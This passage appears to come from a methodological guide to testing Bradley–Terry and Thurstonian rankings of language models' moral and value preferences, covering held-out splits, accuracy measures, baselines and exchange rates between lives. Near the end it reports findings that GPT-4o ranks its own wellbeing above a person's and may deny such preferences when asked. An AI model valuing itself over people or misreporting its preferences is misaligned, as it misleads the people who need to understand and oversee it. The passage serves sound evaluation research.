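Only the 496 pairs can go into the Bradley–Terry fit. The fit gives no score to a character that appears in none of those pairs, so it can't predict the other 284. Those predictions have to come from the characters' attributes.

Biologists who predict whether two proteins interact use the same three groups. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme from Park and Marcotte, who classified test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their proteins appeared in the training data. Park and Marcotte found that programs did significantly better on test pairs whose members also appeared in the training data, according to *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions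 using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks*. A single accuracy across all three groups can therefore hide poor performance on new members.

Whether the lower figure is the right one to report depends on the claim. Held-out pairs are enough to test a ranking of these forty people, but a researcher who wants to say that the model favours the young in general needs to predict choices about people who played no part in the fit. Similarly, *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* reports low scores on drugs absent from the training data and calls them realistic for drugs about which little is known.

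Twenty-eight pairs make a very small test, so the researcher can repeat it by dividing the characters into five groups of eight and holding out each group in turn. That gives 5 × 28 = 140 pairs of two new characters, still less than a fifth of all 780. Ten groups of four would leave 630 pairs for each fit instead of 496, but would test only 60 pairs of two new characters. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) analyses this trade-off for pairs made up of one patient with a disease and one without, where an intermediate number of groups can be best.

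Holding out two groups at a time also covers the pairs across groups. There are ten ways to choose two of the five groups, and each gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs across the two groups, for a total of 640. Adding the 140 pairs inside the groups gives all 780. However, each fit for the pairs across groups can use only 24 characters and 276 pairs.

Losing pairs can change the result. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), resampling the items left an average of only 1,603 of the 4,000 judged pairs, because a pair was kept only if both of its items were drawn. The method then found about 16 features instead of 21. Poor predictions for new characters may therefore mean that the model was fitted to too little data. The researcher can check this by fitting it to the same number of pairs without removing any characters.

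### Random splits, repeated splits and cross-validation

The simplest test is a single random split. Setting aside 20 per cent of the 780 pairs gives 156 test pairs and leaves 624 for the fit. If the ranking is correct for 90 per cent of pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Setting aside 5 per cent gives only 39 test pairs, which doubles the standard error to 4.8 points and leaves, on average, about five of the forty characters in no test pair. The standard error depends on the number of test pairs rather than the share held out, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* could hold out 5 per cent because its larger sets of options still gave hundreds of test pairs.

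A single split can also give a lucky result. Repeating it with new random draws shows how much the result depends on which pairs landed in the test. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* repeats each of its tests ten times and reports the average and standard deviation. The Alignment Forum post *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranks values such as "copyright respect" from models' answers to 43,960 chat questions. It uses fifty random splits, fitting each ranking to 90 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest. The post doesn't say whether questions about the same two values stayed on the same side of a split. If some did not, the test partly measured how consistently the models chose between the same two values.

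Repeated splits can make results look more precise than they are. With forty characters and 78 test pairs per split, results near 90 per cent would vary by about 3 points from one split to the next. Dividing that by the square root of 50, as if the fifty results were independent, gives a standard error of less than half a point. But all fifty splits reuse the same 780 pairs, and even 780 independent pairs would leave a standard error of 1.1 points. The pairs aren't independent either. As *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) points out, the same objects appear in different pairs, so one oddly worded character can spoil 39 predictions.

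K-fold cross-validation uses the pairs more evenly. With five folds it works like this:

1. Shuffle the 780 pairs and divide them into five folds of 156.
2. Fit the scores to four of the folds and predict every pair in the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has served once as the test.
4. Compare all 780 predictions with the model's choices.

Five-fold cross-validation gives every pair exactly one prediction, from scores fitted without that pair, whereas repeated random splits may test one pair nine times and another only twice. Using ten folds would leave 702 pairs for each fit instead of 624, which rarely matters with so many pairs per character. The number of folds matters more in a sparse design, such as one with 120 pairs, because holding out a fold removes a larger part of the information about a character. The researcher should then also check that every training set still connects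 all forty characters.

Cross-validation produces five slightly different rankings. The usual practice, which Tim follows, is to publish a separate ranking fitted to all the data and report the cross-validation accuracy beside it. That accuracy is probably slightly lower than the published ranking's, because each of the five rankings was fitted to a little less data.

### Why the test pairs come first

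Adaptive selection favours close pairs, so the timing of the split can change the result a great deal. Suppose again that forty characters have true Bradley–Terry scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and that the researcher knows these scores exactly. The higher-scoring character wins 76 per cent of single choices over all 780 pairs, 63 per cent over the 345 pairs at most ten places apart in the ranking, and 87 per cent over the other 435.

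Testing on the pairs that an adaptive procedure selected will give a result nearer to 63 per cent, while testing on the leftover pairs will give one nearer to 87, even though the model and the scores are the same. The bias is smaller in practice because the procedure starts with random pairs, but its size depends on the settings, and it is hard to correct afterwards.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* held out 5 per cent of its pairs first, then let the adaptive procedure choose only from the rest. The procedure published by Mazeika and colleagues draws candidates from all unanswered pairs, so anyone who reuses it has to remove the test pairs from that list. Otherwise, the optional step that fills in predicted answers might fill in a test pair, and the test would then compare the ranking with its own prediction.

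The researcher should ask the model about the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, with the same number of repeats in each order. Mixing the two sets together is also better than leaving the test pairs until the end, in case the provider changes the model in between.

### Near-duplicates and repeated tests

Separating pairs by name doesn't prevent leaks between duplicate characters. For example, one of two descriptions of a sixty-year-old surgeon may be compared with the burglar in training and the other compared with him in the test. With one score per character, the leak is fairly small, because the two surgeons have separate scores and only the burglar's score is shared. If the predictions come from attributes, the two descriptions are identical and the leak is complete. Ahmadian and colleagues make the same point about tests on unseen proteins, which also need a check for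 similar proteins in the training data.

The remedy is to group near-duplicates and treat each group as a single character when splitting. Finding them takes judgement. Tim asked a language model to merge value labels with nearly the same meaning, which reduced 3,302 labels to 2,940, but kept all 3,302 in the main ranking. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* reports verifying that no source article contributed to both sides of its split, but acknowledges that this could not rule out a paraphrase from a different article.

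Options that differ only in a number also need grouping. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the score almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 within the same religion, species or country. Comparing sixty Kenyans with one Russian is therefore not entirely new if the fit has already used other numbers of Kenyans and Russians. To test the preference between the countries, the researcher would have to hold out every comparison between Kenyans and Russians, whatever the numbers.

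A test set also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between methods. If a researcher tries several penalties, both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstonian model, and three ways of treating refusals, then reports whichever combination does best on the held-out pairs, part of its lead will be due to luck. If someone made twenty sets of predictions for 39 test pairs by tossing coins, the best set would be right about 65 per cent of the time on average, although none of the sets was made by a method better than chance. Real alternatives resemble each other much more than coin tosses do, so picking the best usually inflates the score by less, but it always biases the score upward.

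To avoid this, the researcher can set aside 156 pairs for the final test, compare the alternatives by five-fold cross-validation on the other 624, and then test the chosen method once on the 156. The cross-validation should use the same kind of split as the final test. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) notes that the best settings for such predictions depend crucially on how the test pairs overlap with the training pairs, so a penalty that works best for new pairs of known characters may be wrong for new characters.

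Editing the characters also counts as tuning. Suppose the ranking fails on most held-out pairs that include the retired fisherman, so a researcher decides his description is ambiguous and rewrites it. The new description may well be better, but the held-out pairs have now influenced the set of characters. The researcher needs to collect new answers from the model for pairs that include the fisherman, and should report accuracy on pairs that nobody had looked at when the description changed.

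## Scoring the predictions on held-out pairs

The Bradley–Terry scores predict that the model will save the nurse rather than the burglar 94.1 per cent of the time. The researcher then checks the held-out answers and finds, say, that the model saved the nurse in nine out of ten.

Suppose the model chooses the higher-scoring character in nine of ten answers on a held-out pair. Accuracy per pair counts this as one correct prediction, because the model chose that character more often. Accuracy per choice counts each answer separately, giving nine correct predictions and one error. The two figures can differ widely: if the model chooses the higher-scoring character in six of ten answers on every held-out pair, accuracy is 100 per cent per pair but only 60 per cent per choice. When the answers split five to five, the model has chosen neither character more often. Counting such a pair as half correct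 is reasonable, since a guess would be right half the time on average, but the results should include the number of these pairs.

Neither kind of accuracy makes any use of the figure 94.1. A prediction of 51 per cent for the nurse would have earned the same marks. Log loss does use it. For each choice, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the ranking gave to the character the model actually chose. If the ranking predicts the nurse with probability p and the model saves her k times out of n, the average is

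log loss = −[ k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p) ] / n.

Squared error is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 when the model saves the nurse and 0 when it doesn't. Lower is better for both measures.

| Prediction for the nurse | Model saves her | Pair | Log loss per choice | Squared error per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.1% | 9 of 10 | Right | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 94.1% | 2 of 10 | Wrong | 2.28 | 0.71 |
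| 50% | Any number | No prediction | 0.69 | 0.25 |

A confident mistake raises log loss far more than a hesitant one. If the model saves the nurse only twice, the ranking scores much worse than predicting 50 per cent for every pair. Overconfidence also raises log loss when the ranking has the right favourite. A prediction of 99.99 per cent, with the nurse saved nine times, has a log loss of 0.92, also worse than predicting 50 per cent. A prediction of exactly 100 per cent has an infinite log loss after one contrary answer. Log loss therefore depends heavily on the penalty used in the fit, while squared error never exceeds 1.

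Both measures have a floor above zero. If the model saves the nurse 90 per cent of the time, a perfect prediction still has an average squared error of 0.09 per choice, because single answers vary. Chawla and colleagues cancel the floor by reporting only the mean squared error of a standard Bradley–Terry fit minus that of a more elaborate fit on the same held-out pairs. This is a good way to compare two fits, but a reader can't tell from the difference how often either fit is right.

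Grouping the held-out pairs by predicted probability also helps. When the ranking gives one character about a 90 per cent chance of being chosen, the model should choose that character in about 90 per cent of its answers. If it chooses that character in 99 per cent, the scores are too close together, perhaps because of a heavy penalty. If the figure is 75 per cent, they are too far apart. The order of the characters may be right in either case.

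### Baselines

Accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a simpler method on the same pairs. Most papers compare it only with random guessing, which is right 50 per cent of the time.

A rule that uses only position is a more demanding baseline. It always predicts the first character, or always the second, depending on which position the model chose more often in the training data. The earlier model that strongly favoured the first option saved the nurse 98 per cent of the time when she came first and 12 per cent when she came second. The position rule predicts 93 per cent of those choices correctly, while a ranking that correctly puts the nurse higher predicts 55 per cent. Averaging the two orders hides this difference, so the researcher should score the position rule on single choices.

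Comparing the ranking with a rule based on one attribute shows how much of the ranking's accuracy that attribute can explain. In the grid of four ages, two sexes and five occupations, the two characters differ in age in 600 of the 780 pairs. Suppose the model favours the younger one in 85 per cent of those. A rule that predicts the younger character, and picks at random when the ages are equal, gets on average 510 + 90 = 600 pairs right, or 77 per cent. A ranking with an accuracy of 80 per cent is 30 points better than chance but only 3 points better than this rule, so a preference for younger characters explains most of its improvement over chance.

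The same calculation works for *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026), which asked eight models which of two films they preferred. Of the 200 films, 120 were on a list of critics' favourites and 80 were only commercially successful. In pairs with one film of each kind, every model usually chose the critics' film. If the published win rates held for all such pairs, a rule that always predicts the critics' film in them, and guesses in the other pairs, would be right in about 60 to 69 per cent of all 19,900 possible pairs, depending on the model.

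Jee and Shaw's rankings correctly predicted 68.9 to 83.0 per cent of held-out pairs. The comparison is rough because their test contained more close pairs than a random sample would. But whether critics had put each film on a list probably explains a good part of the accuracy above 50 per cent.

### The repeatability ceiling

The best possible accuracy is usually below 100 per cent as well, because a model contradicts itself. Take three held-out pairs in which the model favours one character 80, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. A ranking has to name one character for each pair. If the model chooses that character with probability p, the prediction is right with probability p, and naming the other character would be right with probability 1 − p. Nothing beats the larger of the two, so the ceiling is their average over the pairs:

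ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p) = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 83.3 per cent.

A ranking can get at most 83.3 per cent of single choices right on these pairs. The maximum for accuracy per pair is higher, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of answers per pair grows, provided that no pair is exactly even.

Interpreting an accuracy of 65 per cent requires the ceiling. The model may be noisy, choosing one character 65 per cent of the time in every pair, with the ranking always correctly predicting which character it favours. Alternatively, the model may always give the same answer to a given pair, but the ranking predicts the wrong character in 35 per cent of the pairs.

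| | Noisy model | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per choice | 65% | 65% |
| Repeatability ceiling | 65% | 100% |
| Chance that two answers about the same pair agree | 54.5% | 100% |
| Pairs right, with ten answers each | 75%, and 15% tied | 65% |

Log loss doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If the ranking predicts 65 per cent for the favourite in every pair, log loss is 0.65 per choice in both columns. Repeating the questions does distinguish them, because the noisy model will give a different answer in almost half of all repeats. No other ranking could predict the noisy model's choices better, but if the ranking is wrong, a better account of the choices may exist and is worth looking for.

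Most results will lie between these extremes. If accuracy is 65 per cent and the ceiling is 80, inconsistency accounts for 20 of the 35 missing percentage points and the ranking for the other 15. Some of those 15 may come from scores based on too few choices, which more data would fix.

Estimating the ceiling from the share of the more common answer in each pair gives too high a figure for pairs that are nearly even. With ten answers to a pair whose true ceiling is 50 per cent, the estimate would average 62 per cent, because chance usually makes one answer more common. Alternatively, the researcher can use half of the answers about a pair to guess the favourite and score that guess on the other half. This estimate is on average a little too low, because the guess is sometimes wrong. For the three pairs at 80, 80 and 90 per cent, with five answers in each half, it comes to about 81 per cent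 instead of 83.3. The true ceiling probably lies between the two estimates.

The ceiling depends heavily on temperature, and exact repeats at temperature 0 will put it close to 100 per cent. Jee and Shaw asked each of eight models some questions ten times at that setting. The more common answer to a question made up between 95.9 and 100 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, and three models never changed their answer to a question in 400 calls.

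A model that gives the same answer whenever a dilemma is repeated exactly can still choose the other character when the two options swap places. The ranking predicts the same character in both orders, so it is wrong in one of the two orders whenever the model's choice changes. If the choice changes in 32 per cent of pairs and the model is otherwise consistent, the ranking can be right in at most 68 + 32/2 = 84 per cent of cases.

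Jee and Shaw report that their rankings recover 82 to 90 per cent of the maximum accuracy that each model's consistency allows. For the least accurate model, at 68.9 per cent, that implies a ceiling between 77 and 84 per cent. A ceiling calculated from exact repeats would have been at least 95.9 per cent. Theirs is probably lower because it was based on their main data, which showed the films in random order and so would include reversals.

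The figure "82 per cent of the maximum" also sounds better than it is, because with a ceiling of 84 per cent, a coin toss already gets 60 per cent of the maximum. Measuring from 50 per cent is fairer. A ranking that scores 68.9 per cent has then covered (68.9 − 50) / (84 − 50), or 56 per cent, of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

### Easy pairs and missing ties

Adding easy pairs is the simplest way to raise accuracy. Suppose a ranking of forty ordinary people is right on 75 per cent of their 780 pairs. The researcher then adds ten murderers, and the model always saves an ordinary person over a murderer. This adds 400 pairs that the ranking gets right and 45 pairs between murderers, on which it does no better than guessing. Accuracy over all 1,225 pairs rises to 82 per cent, although the ranking of the forty people has not improved.

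Researchers can include murderers if the question is about murderers, but the overall accuracy then depends on how many murderers they wrote. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs of ordinary people solves this problem. If a set has no such obvious groups, the researcher can report accuracy by the size of the gap between the two characters' fitted scores. A ranking that is right on 98 per cent of the pairs with the widest gaps and 55 per cent of those with the narrowest has sorted the characters into rough groups but barely ordered them within each group.

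Leaving out near-ties also raises the reported accuracy. In a test with 78 held-out pairs, the model might choose the same character at least eight times out of ten in 48 of them. If the ranking predicts 46 of these and 17 of the other 30 correctly, its accuracy is 63 of 78, or 81 per cent. A researcher who counts only clear preferences will report 46 of 48, or 96 per cent.

It is better to report the score on held-out pairs both with and without the close ones, and to give the number of pairs behind each figure. A pair that splits five to five has no right answer to predict, which is a reasonable argument for leaving close pairs out. However, the researcher can tell which pairs are close only by looking at the held-out answers, and a reader who wants to know what the model will do in a new pair doesn't have those answers yet.

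If half of the evenly split pairs in Autenrieth's GPT-5.1 data counted as errors, leaving out all the even splits would have raised his accuracy from 92.79 to 97.5 per cent, with the same scores and the same answers.

### How precise is the accuracy?

An accuracy of 80 per cent on 78 held-out pairs has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 78), or 4.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 71 to 89 per cent. This excludes the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one.

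The formula assumes the 78 pairs are unrelated, but each of the forty characters appears in about four of them. If the retired fisherman's score is far too high, all four predictions involving him may be wrong, which would lower accuracy by 5 points. The true uncertainty is therefore usually larger than 9 points when generalizing to other characters of the same kind, because another set might contain no characters with such inaccurate scores, or several.

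The interval narrows slightly, to about 8.4 points, if the conclusions are only about these forty characters, because the 78 pairs are then a random tenth of a fixed list of 780.

A rough check is to remove each character in turn, with all of that character's test pairs, and recompute the accuracy. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent without the fisherman, for example, the report should include that result.

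Comparing two methods on the same test pairs is more precise than these intervals suggest, because pairs that both methods get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Suppose a ranking with a heavy penalty gets 62 of 78 pairs right and one with a light penalty gets 66. They disagree on eight pairs, and the ranking with the light penalty gets six of those right. Eight coin tosses give six or more heads about 14 per cent of the time, so the difference is weak evidence for the light penalty.

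### Fifty splits of a value ranking

In his Alignment Forum post on value rankings, Tim tested at least five models with one procedure and got very different accuracies. His data come from *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, which a different Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. A model's answer to each of the 43,960 questions can express two values, and another language model, the autograder, scores how strongly the answer expresses each.

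In one question, a volunteer on a police case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and recommended working with the police. The autograder gave this answer 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so "legal justice" is the stronger value in the answer.

Over Tim's fifty random 90/10 splits, the fitted scores predicted the winners of held-out contests with these accuracies:

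| Model | Accuracy on held-out contests |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.4% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |

The difference between o4-mini and o3 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far larger than chance could produce in tests of up to 4,396 contests each.

Accuracy measures something different here because these rankings are of values rather than characters. When comparing characters, the model picks between fixed texts by name. Here it answers a question and the autograder decides which value won, so the autograder's mistakes also lower the accuracy. A narrow win, such as 2 to 0, gives the same winner as 6 to 0. Two questions about the same pair of values can also describe quite different situations, so a model that favours "legal justice" in one and "experience sharing" in the other may be responding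 sensibly to the details.

The data are also sparse. The 3,302 values appear in an average of about 27 contests each, and the contests cover less than 1 per cent of the 5.4 million possible pairs. Some of the errors in the value rankings must come from scores based on very few contests.

Tim concludes that Grok-4 appears to have the strongest value preferences of the models he tested, and the fitted scores are consistent with this. Grok-4's scores for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" are 7.10 apart, which implies that "dramatic craft" wins 99.9 per cent of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap is 1.73, which implies a win rate of 85 per cent, and contests are harder to predict when the gap is narrower.

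The low accuracies are harder to interpret. o4-mini's answers may often express both values about equally, making the winner nearly random. Or o4-mini may have firm priorities that change with the situation, which one ranking can't capture. Collecting several answers to each question would distinguish these explanations, because the winner would vary between answers to the same question only in the first case.

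Tim compares his results with 50 per cent, but many of the questions favour one of their two values. A rule similar to a position-only rule would always predict the value that the question favours. If that rule were right 65 per cent of the time for o4-mini, it would predict more accurately than the ranking.

High accuracy also doesn't mean that two models have similar values. Claude's and Grok's rankings each predict their own model's held-out contests well, but the rankings are negatively correlated, so values near the top of one tend to be low in the other. Nor does accuracy on held-out pairs show whether the rankings carry over to longer conversations or to refusals, which Tim also tested.

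### Published scores side by side

| Study | Options | Test | Result | Main influence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Groups saved, and policies | 5% of pairs, one random split | Accuracy 0.889 to 1.000 | Many pairs differ in the number saved, which makes them easy |
| Jee and Shaw | 200 films | Pairs, in five folds | Accuracy 0.689 to 0.830 | Adaptive selection favours close pairs |
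| Tim | 3,302 values | 10% of contests, fifty random splits | Accuracy 0.624 to 0.881 | Few contests per value, and an autograder picks the winner |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 Moral Machine characters and three other sets | Pairs, in five folds | Difference in squared error | Depends on the fit used for comparison |

This table doesn't establish that models have firmer preferences about saving lives than about films, though they may, because the test pairs were chosen differently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* drew its test pairs at random before any adaptive selection, so lopsided pairs appear about as often as they do among all pairs. Jee and Shaw first gave every film about fifteen comparisons, then paired films with similar scores, and spent the rest of their budget mainly on films near the top. Their folds are drawn from these comparisons, so they contain fewer lopsided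 pairs. Testing the same models on a random sample of film pairs would almost certainly have given higher accuracy.

Applying the 0.85 threshold from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* to the other studies would mislead too, because a threshold suits only the kind of pairs it was chosen for. Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed it in Tim's data, but none of Jee and Shaw's eight models would have in theirs. Failing it doesn't make the film rankings unusable, since with a ceiling of 84 per cent even a perfect ranking would fail.

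Some published figures, such as Autenrieth's, don't belong in the table because they are in-sample. Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of models by size is more informative than a comparison across studies because they used the same outcomes for every model. However, their adaptive procedure may have selected different pairs for each model, and the ceilings probably differed too.

To compare how predictable two models' preferences are, a researcher has to ask both models about the same randomly chosen held-out pairs, at the same temperature and with the same number of repeats in each order. The researcher also has to report each accuracy with its ceiling, the highest accuracy any ranking could reach for that model. If model A reaches 78 per cent with a ceiling of 80 and model B reaches 84 with a ceiling of 97, B's answers are easier to predict, but A's ranking is closer to its ceiling.

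## Trade-offs between attributes, and choices about new characters

A Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian fit scores characters without using their descriptions, so it can't predict choices about a character written after the fit, such as a 30-year-old woman who cares for a disabled brother. To predict those choices, the researcher has to estimate how much each attribute adds to a score.

### From scores to weights

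An attribute model gives each attribute a weight w and adds up the weighted attributes to get a character's score:

θᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for character i, for example an age in years, or 1 for a conviction and 0 for none. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a logit model,

ln[ P / (1 − P) ] = Σₖ wₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ),

where P is the probability of choosing i over j. Any program for logistic regression can estimate the weights from the differences between the two characters in each pair. An attribute with the same value on both sides drops out.

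Suppose the fit gives −0.02 per year of age, +1.0 for caring for a dependant and −1.5 for a criminal conviction. Four people who weren't in the fit then get these scores:

| New character | Age | Caring | Conviction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer of 30 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Person of 30 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Carer of 80 | −1.6 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Convict of 20 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

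The 30-year-old carer scores 2.3 higher than the 20-year-old convict, so the language model should favour the carer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.3) = 0.91. The 80-year-old carer ties with the 30-year-old who has no dependants, because caring offsets 1.0 / 0.02 = 50 years of age. A conviction lowers a character's score as much as 75 extra years of age.

Ratios like these can be very uncertain when the weight in the denominator is small, and a report that gives only the ratio hides this. Suppose the characters are 20, 40, 60 or 80 years old, half of them are carers, half have a conviction, and caring is estimated to offset an age difference of 50 years. With 7,800 choices, the weight for age has a standard error of about 0.0008, and the interval around the estimate runs from 46 to 54 years. With 120 choices, the standard error is about 0.007, and the interval runs from 30 to about 145 years,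 even if the weight for caring is exactly right.

The simple sum also makes assumptions that can fail. A single weight for age treats the step from 5 to 25 like the step from 60 to 80, which a separate weight for each age group would avoid. The sum assumes that a conviction lowers a carer's score as much as anyone else's. If a conviction affects the language model's choices less when the character is a carer, the fit needs an extra weight that applies only to characters with both attributes. The sum can't account for anything the researcher didn't record, such as how warmly a description is written.

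Researchers can measure how much the attribute weights miss by testing them on held-out pairs of known characters. Suppose forty separate character scores correctly predict the model's choice in 88 per cent of those pairs. If three attribute weights predict 86 per cent, the three attributes explain nearly everything a ranking can. If the weights predict only 70 per cent, the descriptions differ in some other way that affects the model's choices. Testing predictions about new characters is harder and requires holding out whole characters.

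Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, replaced the simple sum with a small neural network trained on human choices from the Moral Machine. They described each side by how many of each of 23 types it contained. The network predicted the human choice correctly about 77 per cent of the time on 1.7 million held-out scenes, each of which occurs only once in the data. Making the network larger barely helped. Because each of these scenes has only one answer, they can't be used to measure how often people disagree about the same scene, so it isn't clear how far 77 per cent is from the highest achievable accuracy. Goel and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of a simple rule such as always saving the larger group.

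Some tests of attribute models are more lenient than they look. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fits linear weights to each user's answers, checks them on ten further random questions, and reports accuracy at several tolerances δ. A prediction counts as correct if the option the user chose scores no more than δ below the other one. With δ at 0.1, for example, a prediction is correct even if the chosen option scores 0.05 lower. Raising δ therefore never reduces accuracy, and the accuracy at δ = 0 is the one to compare with other studies.

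### Average effects and the distance from people

Moral Machine studies usually report each attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE) instead of a weight. A weight is the amount an attribute shifts the log-odds in any pair, while an AMCE is a change in probability that depends on the set of scenes.

With the invented weights, a person of 20 scores 0.8 higher than a person of 60. The language model saves the younger one in 69 per cent of choices and the older one in 31 per cent, so the AMCE of age is 0.38. If each person also has an even chance of having a conviction, many choices depend mainly on the conviction, and the AMCE of age drops to 0.31, even though the weight of age is still −0.02 per year.

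AMCEs can't simply be added together to predict a choice either. Being 20 rather than 60 raises a person's chance of being preferred to 19 points above 50 per cent, and having no conviction raises it to 32 points above 50 when ages are equal. Adding both effects to 50 gives a 20-year-old without a conviction a 101 per cent chance of being preferred to a 60-year-old with one. The logit model gives 91 per cent.

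AMCEs are useful for comparing language models with people on the same scenes. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this for 75 configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some of them were the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Most answered 10,000 scenes and the reasoning ones 5,000. For each configuration he computed the nine AMCEs and measured the distance to the nine human values,

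D = √( Σₖ (model's AMCEₖ − people's AMCEₖ)² ).

The distance D shrank with model size S roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 per cent closer to people, and a model must be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size explained half of the variance in D (both on logarithmic scales), so models of the same size can differ considerably. Release date explained nothing more once size was in the analysis, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so a trend had little time to show.

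Reasoning also brought models, mostly small ones, closer to people. If the analysis uses billions of parameters as its unit of size, the fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 31 per cent at one billion parameters and 21 per cent at ten billion, and makes no difference at around 640 billion.

Takemoto describes the result as a scaling law for moral judgment, but D measures only how far a model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones, not the direction of the difference. The human AMCE for age is 0.49. A language model that matched people on the other eight factors would be 0.5 away from them if its age effect were 0.99, and also if it were −0.01, which would mean it almost ignored age. A model that answers at random has nine AMCEs near zero, so its distance is about the length of the vector of human AMCEs. Part of the improvement with size may therefore mean only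 that larger models read the scenes and answer consistently.

Label bias could contribute too. The study follows the procedure of Takemoto's earlier work, and Oh and Demberg found the scenes in his first test badly unbalanced between the two labels. If the new scenes have the same imbalance, a label bias that shrinks as models get larger would look like growing agreement with people. Running a few small and large models on balanced scenes would show whether this happens.

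### Exchange rates between lives

The 50 years that caring offsets are an exchange rate between two attributes. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between numbers of lives. They wrote options that each combined a group with a quantity, fitted Thurstonian scores to the choices as usual, and then drew a curve through the scores for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

N is the number of lives, b_X is the score of a single life and a_X is the slope, which sets how quickly the score rises with N. Because the score depends on the logarithm of N, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

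To find the exchange rate between two groups X and Y, the researcher sets the two curves equal and solves for N:

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y

N = exp[ (a_Y ln M + b_Y − b_X) / a_X ]

N is the number of lives in X that the model values as much as M lives in Y. If both slopes equal a, the ratio N/M is exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a] for any number of lives. If the slope is 1 and the gap between the values of single lives, b_Y − b_X, is 2.3, the ratio is about ten to one.

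If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of lives. With a slope of 1.0 for X and 1.2 for Y and the same gap, one life in Y is worth ten in X, but a hundred lives in Y are worth about 2,500 in X, or 25 each. Solving for the number of lives in Y that equals one life in X gives a rate of 6.8 to one. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions into a single rate.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treats about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It ranks lives in the United States well below lives in China, which rank below lives in Pakistan. GPT-4o's choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, measured in years of healthy life. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases morally concerning and add that the model may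 deny having any such preference when asked directly.

A ratio of ten to one sounds like a very strong preference, but the formula divides by the slope. It means that the model's preference for a Japanese life over an American one is as strong as its preference for ten American lives over one. Either preference could be strong or weak:

| Slope a | Gap between single lives | Chooses one Japanese life over one American | Exchange rate |
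|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 95% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% | 10 to 1 |

These figures assume a σ of 1 for every option. In the bottom row, the model hardly distinguishes between the countries, but its choices also hardly depend on numbers, so the division makes a slight preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues removed groups whose scores had a mean squared error above 0.05 relative to the fitted curve. This filter doesn't exclude the bottom row, since a nearly flat line can fit closely.

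A paper that reports an exchange rate therefore also needs to report the slope, the choice probability at equal numbers, and an uncertainty interval for the rate. The interval matters because the rate depends exponentially on the gap. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.2 in the gap changes the rate by a factor of about 1.5.

Position bias does not move the point of indifference if the two orders are averaged. Averaging shrinks the measured gaps, but two options of equal value still split evenly. The researcher can also test that point directly by asking the model to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life. If the curves are right, the model should choose each option about half the time.

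The way the question is asked is a greater source of doubt. Mazeika and colleagues describe both options as observations about the state of the world and ask which implied state the model would prefer. News that somebody in a poor country has survived an illness may imply more than the same news from a rich one, for example that care has reached a place that lacked it. That might explain why Pakistan ranks above the United States, but not why Japan does. The researchers varied the wording, and even put the questions after long software logs, with little effect on the scores. But they kept the same basic question throughout, and asking "Which group should the rescuer save?" could give quite different rates.

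### People described by two acts

The attribute model assumes that a person's attributes add up. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* tests this assumption for moral acts with the Moral Composition Arena benchmark. Zhang and colleagues first had ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compare people described by one act each. They used about 1,713 choices per model to give each of the 229 acts an Elo rating. They then paired the acts and had the same models compare people described by these pairs.

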